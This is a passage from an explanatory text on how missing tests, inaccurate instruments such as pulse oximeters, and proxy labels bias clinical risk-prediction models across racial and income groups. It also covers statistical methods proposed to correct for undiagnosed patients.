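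The original model used information from triage, such as age and urgency, and from monitors, such as heart rate. The researchers built two replacements from the same later data. One was simply retrained with the old inputs. The other, the update, also received the results of 25 common laboratory tests and a flag for whether the patient had any of these tests. The researchers used each model to list the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk, as a department might do to decide whom to look at first.

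The table shows the percentage of admitted patients who were on the list ("caught") and the percentage of listed patients whom the hospital admitted. The last column shows the remedy the researchers tested. The second hospital, in Boston, supplied 100,000 emergency stays, and they wrote down their hypotheses before training any model on those stays.

| | Retrained on old inputs | Updated with laboratory results | Updated, with separate thresholds |
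|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital: caught, no laboratory results | 18.8 | 4.2 | 18.7 |
| First hospital: caught, with laboratory results | 37.5 | 41.6 | 39.8 |
| First hospital: caught, all admitted patients | 35.9 | 38.4 | 38.1 |
| First hospital: listed patients admitted | 80.2 | 85.8 | 85.0 |
| Second hospital: caught, no laboratory results | 22.6 | 4.9 | 22.4 |
| Second hospital: caught, all admitted patients | 37.8 | 40.6 | 40.1 |

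The update improved overall performance but missed more of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results. AUROC at the first hospital rose from 0.767 to 0.802, and for every admitted patient without results who dropped off the list, about three admitted patients with results joined it. But of the 889 admitted patients without results in a typical test set, the update listed only 38, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. The loss occurred at every list length from 5% to 50% of visits. It also occurred with boosted trees, a more flexible kind of model, which caught 6.0% of these patients after the update and 20.3% after retraining.

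The new data did this harm only when they improved predictions. In a separate experiment on intensive care and death, adding the text of chest X-ray reports did not improve predictions, and patients without an X-ray kept almost the same ranking as under ordinary retraining.

### Why untested patients fell down the list

In the linear version of the update, the score before conversion to a risk is

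score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c·h + h·(d₁z₁ + d₂z₂ + …),

where the x's are the old inputs, the z's are the laboratory results, and h is 1 for patients with results and 0 for everyone else. When h is 0, the last two parts vanish. A patient without results can still lose ground in two ways.

Tested patients are admitted more often, so the flag's fitted coefficient, c, raises their scores relative to untested patients. When the researchers added the flag without the laboratory values, the list included 9.6% of the admitted patients who had no results.

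Adding the laboratory results also changed the weights on the old inputs, because the computer fits all the weights together. Older patients were more likely to have laboratory results, so the results supplied some of the information that age had supplied, and the weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. An untested 80-year-old therefore loses some of the points for age without gaining any from laboratory results. With the laboratory values but no flag, the list caught 11.6%. With random numbers in place of the values and no flag, it caught 18.7%, almost the same as after retraining.

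Removing the flag therefore does not reliably fix the problem. When the model predicted intensive care or death instead of admission, the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk included 30.7% of the critically ill patients who had no test results after retraining and 22.7% after the update, with or without the flag. That comparison is less certain because each test set had only about 24 such patients.

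The update improved average calibration for untested patients. It predicted that 26.7% would be admitted, closer to the actual 22.7% than the retrained model's 33.9%. But it harmed the minority of untested patients who were seriously ill, because it lowered the whole group's scores without getting better at identifying who needed admission (AUROC 0.729, against 0.733 after retraining).

A hospital with room for a fixed number of alerts may reasonably prefer the update because its list finds the most people. But an alert may matter most for a patient nobody has investigated yet, and Siddappa and colleagues say this possibility needs a prospective study. They also point out that admission is partly the clinicians' decision. A doctor may order blood tests because they already expect to admit someone, and the model then partly predicts the doctor's intention. Because the updates were simulated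 on past data, the study shows missed alerts but cannot show whether patients came to harm.

### Who loses, and what separate thresholds restore

Admitted patients without laboratory results received fewer alerts in every racial group at both hospitals, and in every age band, sex and insurance group the researchers checked. At the first hospital, the share caught fell from 19.6% to 4.7% for white patients and from 14.2% to 3.9% for Black patients. The largest proportional drop there was among people on Medicaid, from 6.3% to 0.7%. At the second hospital, the largest drop was among Black patients, from 14.9% to 1.6%.

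Most of the racial effect therefore arises because Black patients more often lack test results. At the first hospital, 21% of Black patients' visits had no results after three hours, compared with 15% of white patients' visits. At the second, the shares were 38% and 31%. A comparison of all Black patients with all white patients could miss this. Among admitted patients who did have results at the first hospital, the share caught rose by 6.4 points for Black patients and 2.2 points for white patients, so the update could appear to reduce racial inequality while making things worse for untested Black patients.

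Changing the model recovered only part of the loss. Hiding the laboratory data of a random 30% of tested patients during training raised the share caught to 8.4%. Freezing the original model and adding a separate term for the laboratory results kept untested patients in their original order, but tested patients still moved above them on the list, which caught 7.3%. Using the original model's scores for untested patients and the updated model's scores for everyone else caught 13.9%.

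The remedy that worked kept the scores unchanged and reserved about 6% of the places on the list for untested patients, the same share as after ordinary retraining. Tested patients filled the rest, so each group in effect had its own threshold. This brought untested patients' catch rate back to 18.7% and lowered the overall rate by 0.3 points. Doubling the places for untested patients raised their catch rate to 32.2%, and the overall rate was still 37.2%, higher than after retraining.

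However, somebody has to choose the share of places that goes to untested patients, and copying the retrained model's share also copies any unfairness in it. The share also doesn't determine which untested patients get those places. At the first hospital, separate thresholds caught 11.7% of admitted Black patients without test results, still below the 14.2% caught after retraining.

### Instruments that misread dark skin

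Even when a measurement is taken, it can be less accurate for some patients than for others. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed skin pigmentation among the factors that can affect the accuracy of these devices.

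The most direct way to check a pulse oximeter is to compare its reading with a sample of arterial blood taken at almost the same time. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) did this for readings of 92% to 96%, which would reassure most clinicians, and counted how often the true saturation was below 88%. At the University of Michigan's hospital this happened in 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In intensive-care data from 178 hospitals the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The comparison included only patients who had an arterial sample, who are sicker than most, so the rates may be lower among other patients.

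The error can also lead to a missing test. Clinicians often take an arterial blood sample because an oximeter reading worries them, so patients whose low oxygen the oximeter misses are less likely to have the test that would detect it.

Severity scores use oximeter readings directly. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, gives 3 points for a saturation of 91% or less and 1 point for 94% or 95%. A score of 3 on any single measurement triggers an urgent review. A patient whose true saturation is 91% but whose oximeter shows 94% gets 1 point and, if nothing else is abnormal, no urgent review.

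Intensive-care units use the SOFA score to rate the failure of six organ systems. Its lung component divides the oxygen pressure in arterial blood by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Hospitals without an arterial sample often substitute the oximeter reading for the pressure. An inflated reading makes the ratio too high, so the lungs appear healthier than they are. Staff who trust the reading may also give less oxygen, which raises the ratio further. Since the usual definition of sepsis requires a rise of at least two SOFA points, the error can keep a patient out of a sepsis dataset.

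Machine-learning models use the same readings. The triage tool at Johns Hopkins uses oxygen saturation, and the emergency models of Siddappa and colleagues use its average, minimum, maximum and latest value. Only 5,004 of the 78,475 visits in that study were by Black patients, so a model fitted to such data mostly learns what a reading means in other patients. Suppose 94 of every 100 readings between 92% and 96% come from white patients and 6 from Black patients, and the Michigan error rates apply. A model that uses only the reading would estimate about a 4% chance of dangerously low oxygen for every patient in that range, roughly a third of the true figure for Black patients. Other inputs may correct some of this error, particularly because models can partly infer a patient's race from vital signs.

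Forehead thermometers have the same problem as oximeters. In *Racial Differences in Detection of Fever Using Temporal vs Oral Thermometry Measurements in Hospitalized Patients* (2022), Bhavani, Wiley and colleagues found that forehead thermometers detected fewer fevers than oral thermometers in Black patients, with no significant difference in white patients. Many warning scores and sepsis alerts include temperature.

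### The regulator's position in late 2026

According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the FDA first warned about oximeter accuracy in 2021 and missed its own deadline for draft guidance in the 2024 fiscal year. The draft, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), came out that January and makes non-binding recommendations on how manufacturers should test and label the devices. MedTech Dive reports that the agency also wants makers of oximeters already on the market to check them for unequal performance and submit the data, and that it plans to publish a list of devices labelled as performing equally well across skin tones.

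The FDA has not finalized its draft guidance on oximeters. On 1 October 2026 it published its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year and put the final guidance in the second tier, which it will publish if resources permit, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Until the final guidance is published, the FDA guidance of March 2013 remains in place.

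Manufacturers have acted without waiting for the final text. Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for an oximeter processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. In July 2026 Philips won clearance for a sensor with a root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the true value, of 1.6% across diverse skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). A single figure for everyone does not show whether the sensor still tends to overestimate oxygen levels in people with dark skin. Better sensors also don't correct the readings already on file. If a hospital replaces its oximeters and then trains a model on ten years of records, the same number will mean different things before and after the switch.

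## Undiagnosed patients counted as healthy

A missing test does more harm when the label the model learns to predict also comes from that test. Developers can rarely afford to have doctors review every record, so they take the label from a laboratory result or a diagnosis code. If a record contains neither, they usually label the patient as not having the disease, so someone with undetected diabetes becomes a training example of a person without it.

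### How a missing test becomes a label

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how untested patients are counted as healthy in models that predict sepsis and hospital-acquired infections. Many definitions of sepsis depend on laboratory tests, so a patient who never had the tests counts as negative. Developers defend the practice because hospitals want to score every patient, and a model trained only on tested patients, who are often a small minority, may be reliable only for people like them. The assumption is also correct for most patients, since most untested people are well.

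Write y = 1 for a patient who has the condition, t = 1 for a patient who had the test, and ỹ for the label in the training data. If the test is always right, then

ỹ = y × t,

so the label is 1 only for people who are ill and had the test. *Disparate censorship* is a difference between groups in how often patients are tested, and so in how often their true condition is known. For groups A and B it means that

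P(t = 1 | A) ≠ P(t = 1 | B).

*Undertesting* compares people at the same level of risk, r. Doctors undertest group B relative to group A if

∫ max(0, P(t = 1 | r, A) − P(t = 1 | r, B)) dr > 0,

which means that over some range of risk, a member of B is less likely to get the test than an equally risky member of A.

Comparing testing rates alone can't show whether a group is undertested. A group with less disease may get fewer tests because fewer of its members need them. A group with twice as much disease as another but the same overall testing rate is probably undertested.

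### Two equally ill groups with different recorded rates

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. Doctors test 80 of the ill people in the first group and 50 in the second. The records then show 80 cases in one group and 50 in the other, because

recorded rate = true rate × share of ill people tested.

The recorded rates are 8% and 5%, although the true rate is 10% in both.

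A model whose only useful input is the group, or a postcode that stands in for it, will predict a risk of 8% for everyone in the first group and 5% for everyone in the second. These predictions would look perfectly calibrated when checked against the same records. If a clinic invites people with a predicted risk of 6% or more, it invites the whole first group and nobody from the second. It reaches the 20 undiagnosed people in the first group and misses the 50 in the second.

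If the postcode and every other input that differs between the groups are removed, the model can no longer tell the groups apart. With 130 recorded cases among 2,000 people, it predicts a 6.5% risk for all of them, and everyone gets an invitation. The predicted risk is still too low for both groups, but undertesting no longer causes one group to be ranked below the other.

### When undertesting leads to unequal accuracy

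Chang, Sjoding and Wiens worked out the general conditions under which undertesting makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. They compared the AUROC within each group, and the chance that an ill member of one group outranks a healthy member of the other. The second comparison matters because a model can order people correctly within each group and still place one group too low, as the model that includes the postcode does.

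They distinguished three settings. In the first, both groups have the same mix of inputs, and patients with the same inputs have the same risk regardless of group. The model cannot tell the groups apart, so it is equally accurate for both even if doctors test one of them far less. They consider this setting unrealistic because the inputs usually include proxies for race or sex even when developers leave out race and sex themselves.

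In the second setting, people with the same inputs have the same risk, whichever group they belong to, but one group more often has inputs that indicate high risk, such as high blood pressure. The effect then depends on which group misses out on tests. In an invented example, 100 people have moderate signs of a disease, 100 have strong signs, and all 200 are ill. The lower-risk group makes up 60 of those with moderate signs and 30 of those with strong signs, and the higher-risk group makes up the other 40 and 70.

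| | Moderate signs | Strong signs |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of illness | 100% | 100% |
| Recorded rate if doctors test only the lower-risk group | 60% | 30% |
| Recorded rate if doctors test only the higher-risk group | 40% | 70% |

If doctors underdiagnose the higher-risk group, the model learns that stronger signs mean less disease. If they underdiagnose the lower-risk group, the recorded rates are still too low, but they rise with the signs, so the ranking stays the same. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens proved a version of this result and then simulated it with ten inputs. The gap in accuracy widened as doctors required stronger signs before testing the higher-risk group. When doctors instead required stronger signs before testing the lower-risk group, the difference in AUROC never exceeded 0.01, even when they missed almost all of that group's cases.

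In the third setting, both groups have the same mix of inputs, but the inputs indicate disease differently in each group. For example, women having a heart attack may have different symptoms from men. A model that knows the patient's group can still rank patients by risk equally well in both groups if doctors choose whom to test by the signs that matter in that group, however strong they require those signs to be. If doctors look for men's symptoms in women, the ill women they miss are no longer the mildest cases, and the model ranks women less well. In the simulations, the gap in ranking accuracy between the groups grew as the signs of disease in one group differed more from the signs that prompted a test.

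These theorems assume that the inputs separate ill people from healthy people perfectly, which no real record does. They also apply only to ranking. A model can have an excellent AUROC for a group whose illnesses hardly appear in the data and still predict risks for that group that are far too low, so a clinic with a fixed threshold would overlook its members.

### Testing in two emergency departments

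*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (2024), by Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, examines whether doctors test comparable patients differently. It covers 336,824 emergency visits at a Boston hospital and 541,310 at the University of Michigan's hospital in Ann Arbor. White patients had more tests of almost every kind. In Boston, for example, 69.6% of white patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits included a complete blood count.

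White patients were also nine years older on average, and nurses judged their cases more urgent. The researchers therefore paired each visit by a Black patient with a visit by a white patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score, and discarded visits without a match. This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. The table shows the difference in testing rates among the matched visits, in percentage points. A positive number means white patients had the test more often.

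| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin (a marker of heart damage) | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The University of Michigan press release *Accounting for bias in medical data* (2024) reported that testing rates were up to 4.5% higher for white patients than for comparable Black patients. The differences in the paper's main matched results are smaller, at 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points, and for troponin the testing rate was higher for Black patients.

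A small difference in testing rates can still matter when the test is rare and defines the label. Only about one visit in ten included a blood culture, so a small gap in testing meant that Black patients in Boston had about 8% fewer cultures than matched white patients. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the ones that were done, recorded infections among Black patients would be about 8% too low. This error is much smaller than the one in the worked example, where the second group's recorded rate was 37.5% below the first's.

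The study's weaknesses could make the testing gap look larger or smaller than it was. Triage scores may themselves be biased, although the results were similar when the researchers matched without them. Only 51% of Black patients' visits in Boston and 69% in Michigan had a match. Matched patients may also have differed in ways the four matching variables don't capture, such as other illnesses. Most importantly, the study could not determine how many tests were appropriate, so the differences may reflect too much testing of white patients as well as too little testing of Black patients. The study also leaves out people who never come to an emergency department.

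### Disease that the blood shows and the record does not

UK Biobank tested participants' blood at enrolment without a doctor having to order the tests, so the results show how many cases the health records miss. Jeong and colleagues used them to find missed cases of kidney disease and anaemia as well as diabetes. They counted a kidney result as disease-range if two separate estimates of how fast the kidneys filter blood were both low. For anaemia, they looked for a low haemoglobin level.

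The last three rows of the table extend the earlier comparison of training labels to all three conditions, using boosted trees and again testing 10% of the people without a recorded diagnosis.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a disease-range result | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Share with nothing on record at enrolment | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of those with a record five years later | 81% | 55% | 31% |
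| Cases found per 1,000 tests, trained on recorded diagnoses | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Cases found per 1,000 tests, trained on blood results | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |
| Shortfall from using recorded diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

The shortfall was larger for more serious disease. When the researchers counted only haemoglobin levels below 11 g/dL, the model trained on recorded diagnoses found 48% fewer cases. Logistic regression gave similar results to boosted trees for diabetes and anaemia. For kidney disease the shortfall disappeared, probably because the logistic model had too many inputs and only about 500 unrecorded cases to learn from. When the researchers left out past diagnosis codes, the shortfall returned, at 17%.

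Missing tests explain only part of the underdiagnosis. General practitioners later retested between 85% and 97% of the people with unrecorded disease-range values, depending on the condition. After a first abnormal result in general practice, 81% of people with diabetes-range values had a diagnosis or prescription on record within a year, but only 37% of those with kidney disease and 38% of those with anaemia did. Some doctors may reasonably have decided that a borderline value needed no diagnosis, but even among people whose haemoglobin was at least 2 g/dL below the threshold, only 54% had a record of anaemia within five years. When the label is a diagnosis code, the formula ỹ = y × t therefore undercounts the sick patients labelled healthy, since a patient can have an abnormal test result and still not be diagnosed.

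### Which groups the records miss

The choice of label changed which people the models identified. The table shows sensitivity among people with unrecorded disease, first for the model trained on recorded diagnoses and then for the one trained on blood results.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| White | 18% → 18% | 18% → 28% |
| Non-white | 32% → 89% | 55% → 58% |
| Least deprived fifth of areas | 12% → 20% | 19% → 28% |
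| Most deprived fifth of areas | 25% → 38% | 27% → 35% |

For diabetes, the blood-result label produced a gain of 13 points for people in the most deprived areas and 8 points for those in the least deprived. The gain was by far the largest among non-white participants, but it came with the many extra tests described earlier.

Part of that gain may not reflect real disease, because of the ethnic differences in HbA1c mentioned earlier and because a single reading is unreliable for anyone. When UK Biobank retested a small number of people a few years later, only 10 of the 23 who still had no diagnosis remained in the diabetes range. Converting the biobank's values to the scale used in general practice barely changed the pattern, with sensitivity among non-white participants rising from 36% to 84%. But the conversion corrects for differences between laboratories, not between ethnic groups.

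Anaemia showed the opposite pattern. At enrolment, 45% of people with anaemia in the most deprived areas already had it on record, compared with 34% in the least deprived areas. The figures were 57% for non-white participants and 36% for white participants. Over the next five years, doctors also recorded the remaining cases more often in the most deprived group (36% against 25%) and among non-white participants (44% against 30%). Severity did not explain these differences. Inherited blood disorders such as sickle cell disease, whose codes counted as anaemia, explained only a small part of the difference between ethnic groups.

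A model trained on recorded anaemia put white people and people in affluent areas at a disadvantage. Among participants whose anaemia was unrecorded, it detected 18% of those who were white and 55% of those who were non-white. Training the model on blood results narrowed the gap, because it then detected more of the cases in white participants.

No one has explained why anaemia differs from diabetes, but developers cannot assume that the records always understate disease in the poorer or minority group. The study covers only volunteers who had been with a general practice for at least a year before enrolling, so it provides little evidence about people who rarely see a doctor.

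### Why training only on tested patients can fail

Health records alone cannot show how many cases went undiagnosed. A recorded rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 5% with every ill person tested, or 10% with only half of them tested. Correcting for missed cases requires a measurement or an assumption from outside the recorded labels.

The simplest remedy is to exclude everyone without a test result. This assumes that tested patients resemble untested patients with the same inputs, but doctors also use information the model doesn't have when they decide whom to test. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show that this approach can fail badly for models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs).

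Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, and 50 of them have a heart problem that an ECG cannot detect. Based on pain or blood results, doctors send 40 of these 50 patients and 10 of the other 950 for an invasive test. Of the tested patients with a normal ECG, 80% are ill, compared with 5% of all patients with a normal ECG. Now suppose doctors test all of another 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs and find that 300 are ill. A model trained only on tested patients would estimate the risk at 80% for a normal ECG and 30% for an abnormal one. For the untested patients with a normal ECG, the true risk is about 1%.

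The researchers took three large models already trained on ECGs and trained them further on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among such patients, the models predicted who would get a stent or bypass with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients without any such test, their AUROC for major cardiac events within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478. The two outcomes differ, so the drop is not an exact measure of lost accuracy, but an AUROC below 0.5 is worse than chance and means the models tended to rank patients who had a cardiac event as lower risk than patients who did not.

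Models trained on the kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG still worked among untested patients (0.680 to 0.709). A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, did very badly (0.310). The study did not compare racial or income groups, but this kind of failure occurs among untested patients, who make up a larger share of an undertested group.

### Estimating the missing labels

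*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) keeps the untested patients and estimates their labels using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting a model to the guesses.

The method starts with two models. One predicts illness, using tested patients only. The other predicts each patient's chance of getting the test, t̂, from the inputs and the patient's group. In the expectation step, tested patients keep their results and every untested patient gets a provisional label equal to the current predicted risk, say 0.3. In the maximisation step, the computer refits the illness model to all the labels by minimising

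L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷ × t̂),

where L is a penalty for disagreement, Q is the provisional label or test result, and ŷ is the new predicted risk. The two steps repeat until the predictions settle.

The second term makes the correction. For an untested patient ỹ is 0, so the term lowers the estimated risk, and lowers it more when a test was likely. If doctors usually test similar patients but did not test this one, the patient is probably well, whereas the lack of a test means little if doctors rarely test such patients. With a provisional label of 0.3, one round lowers the best-fitting risk to about 0.24 for a patient who had a 90% chance of a test, but only to 0.29 for a patient who had a 10% chance. Estimated risks therefore fall less for members of an undertested group.

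The method makes three assumptions. First, among patients with the same inputs, group membership affects the chance of being tested but not the chance of being ill, so the method doesn't apply when symptoms differ between groups. Second, tests are accurate. Third, doctors have tested at least some patients who resemble the untested ones, because if the chance of a test is zero, the method leaves its first guess unchanged.

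Chang and Wiens simulated two groups, one of which was half as likely to be ill as the other but twice as likely to be tested. The table gives the median and worst AUROC across many simulated diseases.

| | Median AUROC | Worst AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on tested people only | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.787 | 0.768 |

Models trained by the usual practice of counting untested people as healthy had a median AUROC of 0.657. Expectation-maximisation had the smallest typical gap in accuracy between the two groups, at 0.030 against 0.034 for the next best method (0 means no gap). Its main advantage over training only on tested people was that it was more reliable.

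The team then used 5,301 intensive-care patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture, and hid some of the sepsis labels according to invented testing policies. The corrected model's median AUROC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on every label. According to the University of Michigan, the uncorrected labels made the model worse than random. The corrected model's gap between Black and white patients was 0.105, and three of the eight alternative methods had a smaller gap. The correction therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the evidence that it makes predictions fairer comes mainly from the simulations.

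### Adding facts about the disease

Another approach, from Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, brings in medical knowledge. It models illness and testing together:

risk score = b·x + z

chance of a test = σ(α × risk score + d·x).

Here x is the inputs, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. The term z covers whatever the doctor noticed but nobody recorded, such as how much pain the patient was in. The weights d capture everything that affects testing apart from risk, including screening policy and discrimination. A negative weight for a group means its members get fewer tests than their risk justifies.

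The data alone do not determine these weights well, because the untested patients could in principle all be ill or all be well. The first added constraint, prevalence, requires the average risk across everybody to match a known figure for the population. The second, expertise, requires some inputs to affect testing only through risk. Height, for example, should not change a woman's chance of a mammogram once her cancer risk is known, so its weight in d is zero.

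The team applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 UK Biobank women aged about 45 or younger. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram and 3% of those received a cancer diagnosis. The team set the prevalence at 2%, which implies that the untested women had an average risk of about 1%. Without that constraint, the model's estimated risk eventually fell with age in this range, contrary to what epidemiologists know. Young women who get a mammogram are unusual and often have a worrying reason for it.

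Among the untested women who came back for a later visit, 4.1% of those in the top fifth of predicted risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6% in the bottom fifth. The model also estimated that Black and Asian women got fewer mammograms than their risk justified, but there were too few of them for the estimate to be reliable.

National cancer statistics count diagnoses, so if a country underdiagnoses poor women, a prevalence constraint based on those statistics carries the error into the model. A single national figure also doesn't show how many cases are missed in each group. Researchers would need separate figures for each group, from surveys that tested people regardless of their access to care.

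### Reconstructing when the disease began

If doctors usually find a disease that only gets worse, such as kidney disease, later in one group than in another, they have probably been testing the first group less. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) built a correction on this idea in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*. They used a hidden Markov model, which represents a process whose stages nobody observes directly.

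At each six-month step, a patient has no disease, early disease or late disease, and can never return to an earlier stage. A test reveals the current stage. A patient's chance of being tested depends on their characteristics until the late stage, when it becomes the same for everyone because symptoms or routine blood tests would lead to a diagnosis anyway. The computer uses the dates and results of tests to estimate how fast the disease develops and how often each kind of patient is tested.

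The researchers then estimate the probability that each undiagnosed patient would have had a diagnosis by the end of the study if doctors had tested them as often as patients in a well-monitored reference group. They use that probability to draw a new label at random. Patients who already have a diagnosis keep it. Finally, the researchers train an ordinary prediction model on the revised labels.

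Among 123,460 UK Biobank participants, diabetes had the largest effect on urine testing for kidney disease, with an odds ratio of 10.4. Women had lower odds of a test than men (0.69). Non-white participants had higher odds than white participants (1.49), and people in the most deprived fifth of areas had slightly higher odds than everyone else (1.11). The researchers suspect that doctors tested these two groups more because of illnesses the study had not accounted for. Similarly, Jeong and colleagues found that kidney disease was on record for 79% of non-white participants with disease-range results, compared with 67% of white participants with such results.

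A model trained on the original diagnoses predicted too little disease. There were 155 cases for every 100 predicted among patients without diabetes, and 113 among those with diabetes. After the correction, the figure was 101 in both groups. However, the hidden Markov model had reconstructed these cases, so the agreement is partly a result of the method. The simulations are a better test because the true disease status is known. In the undertested group, the ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from 1.34 to about 1.0 when all the assumptions held. The corrected model still predicted too little disease (1.20) when the test missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, and slightly too much (0.90) when the disease progressed faster in the undertested group.

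Choosing the reference group also takes judgement. The researchers chose white men outside the most deprived fifth who had diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease, because they expected doctors to diagnose this group soonest. But white and less deprived people turned out to get fewer tests, so the researchers suggest that others could leave ethnicity and deprivation out of the adjustment.

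### Testing a random sample

Jeong and colleagues tried to correct for unrecorded disease using blood results from enrolment. They used these results to estimate how likely each kind of person was to have their disease on record, then raised the predicted risk of people whose disease was likely to go unrecorded. With logistic regression, this raised the number of anaemia cases found per 1,000 tests from 57 to 74, about as many as training directly on the blood results (73). For diabetes, the number rose from 15.6 to 18.2, still below the 20.5 from direct training.

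They also repeated the exercise with blood results for a random 10% of the training participants, or about 14,000 people. For diabetes and kidney disease, models trained directly on this sample did as well as the correction, and for anaemia they did better. A health system that can test a random sample may therefore not need an elaborate model of its doctors' decisions. But the sample has to include enough people from small groups and reach people who seldom see a doctor.

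### Models pretrained on sequences of diagnosis codes

Developers pretrain some newer models on patients' diagnosis codes in date order. The model learns to predict the next code, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Every code serves as a label, so the problem of unrecorded disease applies to every condition the model learns to predict, not just one.

The date of a diagnosis code can also be misleading. Of the UK Biobank participants whose first diabetes record came within a year after enrolment, 48% already had a diabetes-range blood result when they enrolled, compared with 13% of those whose first record came two to five years after enrolment. A model that accurately predicts the next code is therefore partly predicting when a doctor will notice a disease that already exists. Jeong and colleagues point out that one such model's developers acknowledge it also learns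 patterns that come only from how the data were collected.

A longer history does not necessarily help. Jeong and colleagues trained their boosted trees with different amounts of information and counted the diabetes cases found per 1,000 tests.

| Inputs | Trained on recorded diagnoses | Trained on blood results |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic and registration details | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Plus use of healthcare | 15.5 | 19.4 |
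| Plus the past year's diagnosis codes | 15.2 | 20.5 |

The extra information improved the model only when the label was a measurement. The falls in the middle column are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence about pretrained models is also indirect, because counts of codes from one year are much cruder than a long sequence. Still, the results suggest that a richer history can help a model predict who gets a diagnosis without helping it find patients whose diagnoses were missed.

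Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task by training it further on a smaller set of labelled patients, and they could use measured results as the labels. Pretraining does not remove the need for measured results. The ECG models in Schubert and colleagues' study were pretrained on large collections of recordings, but they still ranked untested patients worse than chance. Once a hospital uses such a model to decide whom to test, the model's predictions also affect the codes that the next model learns from.

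## Predicting cost in place of need

Undiagnosed patients cause errors in labels meant to record disease. In other models, developers knowingly choose a label that measures something other than what they want to predict. Health records don't show how much help a patient will need next year, so developers use a recorded quantity that tends to rise with need, often the cost of the patient's care. This substitute is called a *proxy label*. *Label bias* is a difference between groups in how well a label matches the condition or need it stands for.

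The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined at a large American academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Outside researchers can rarely see more than a commercial product's scores, but this team also had the algorithm's inputs, the label it was trained to predict, and the patients' later health and costs.

### The programme and its cut-offs

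Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk-scoring tools to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The 2019 paper does not name the tool it studied, but the trade publication ICD10monitor identified it as Optum's Impact Pro in *A Tyranny of Algorithms*.

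At the hospital, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's primary care doctor received information from the system and was asked whether the patient would benefit. Patients with lower scores were not considered.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. Its developers deliberately left out race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

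The study compared 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and 29% through Medicare, so the results do not cover uninsured people or those who have only Medicaid.

### Equal scores and unequal illness

If a score measures need equally well in both groups, patients with the same score should be about equally ill on average, whatever their race:

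E[illness | score, Black] = E[illness | score, white],

where E is the average. The researchers measured illness mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

That count depends on diagnoses, which records can miss, so the researchers also looked at clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier trials and long-term studies linked differences of that size to 7.6% and 30% higher mortality, respectively.

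To see how the gap affected places on the programme, the team simulated a score without it. They swapped white patients just above a cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not known in advance, so the 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a prediction of what a repaired algorithm would achieve.

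Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and had 17.7% of the automatic places. Comparing only these shares would hide their disadvantage, because they had 1.9 active conditions on average, against 1.2 for white patients.

### Why an accurate cost prediction understates need

The algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later incurred $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

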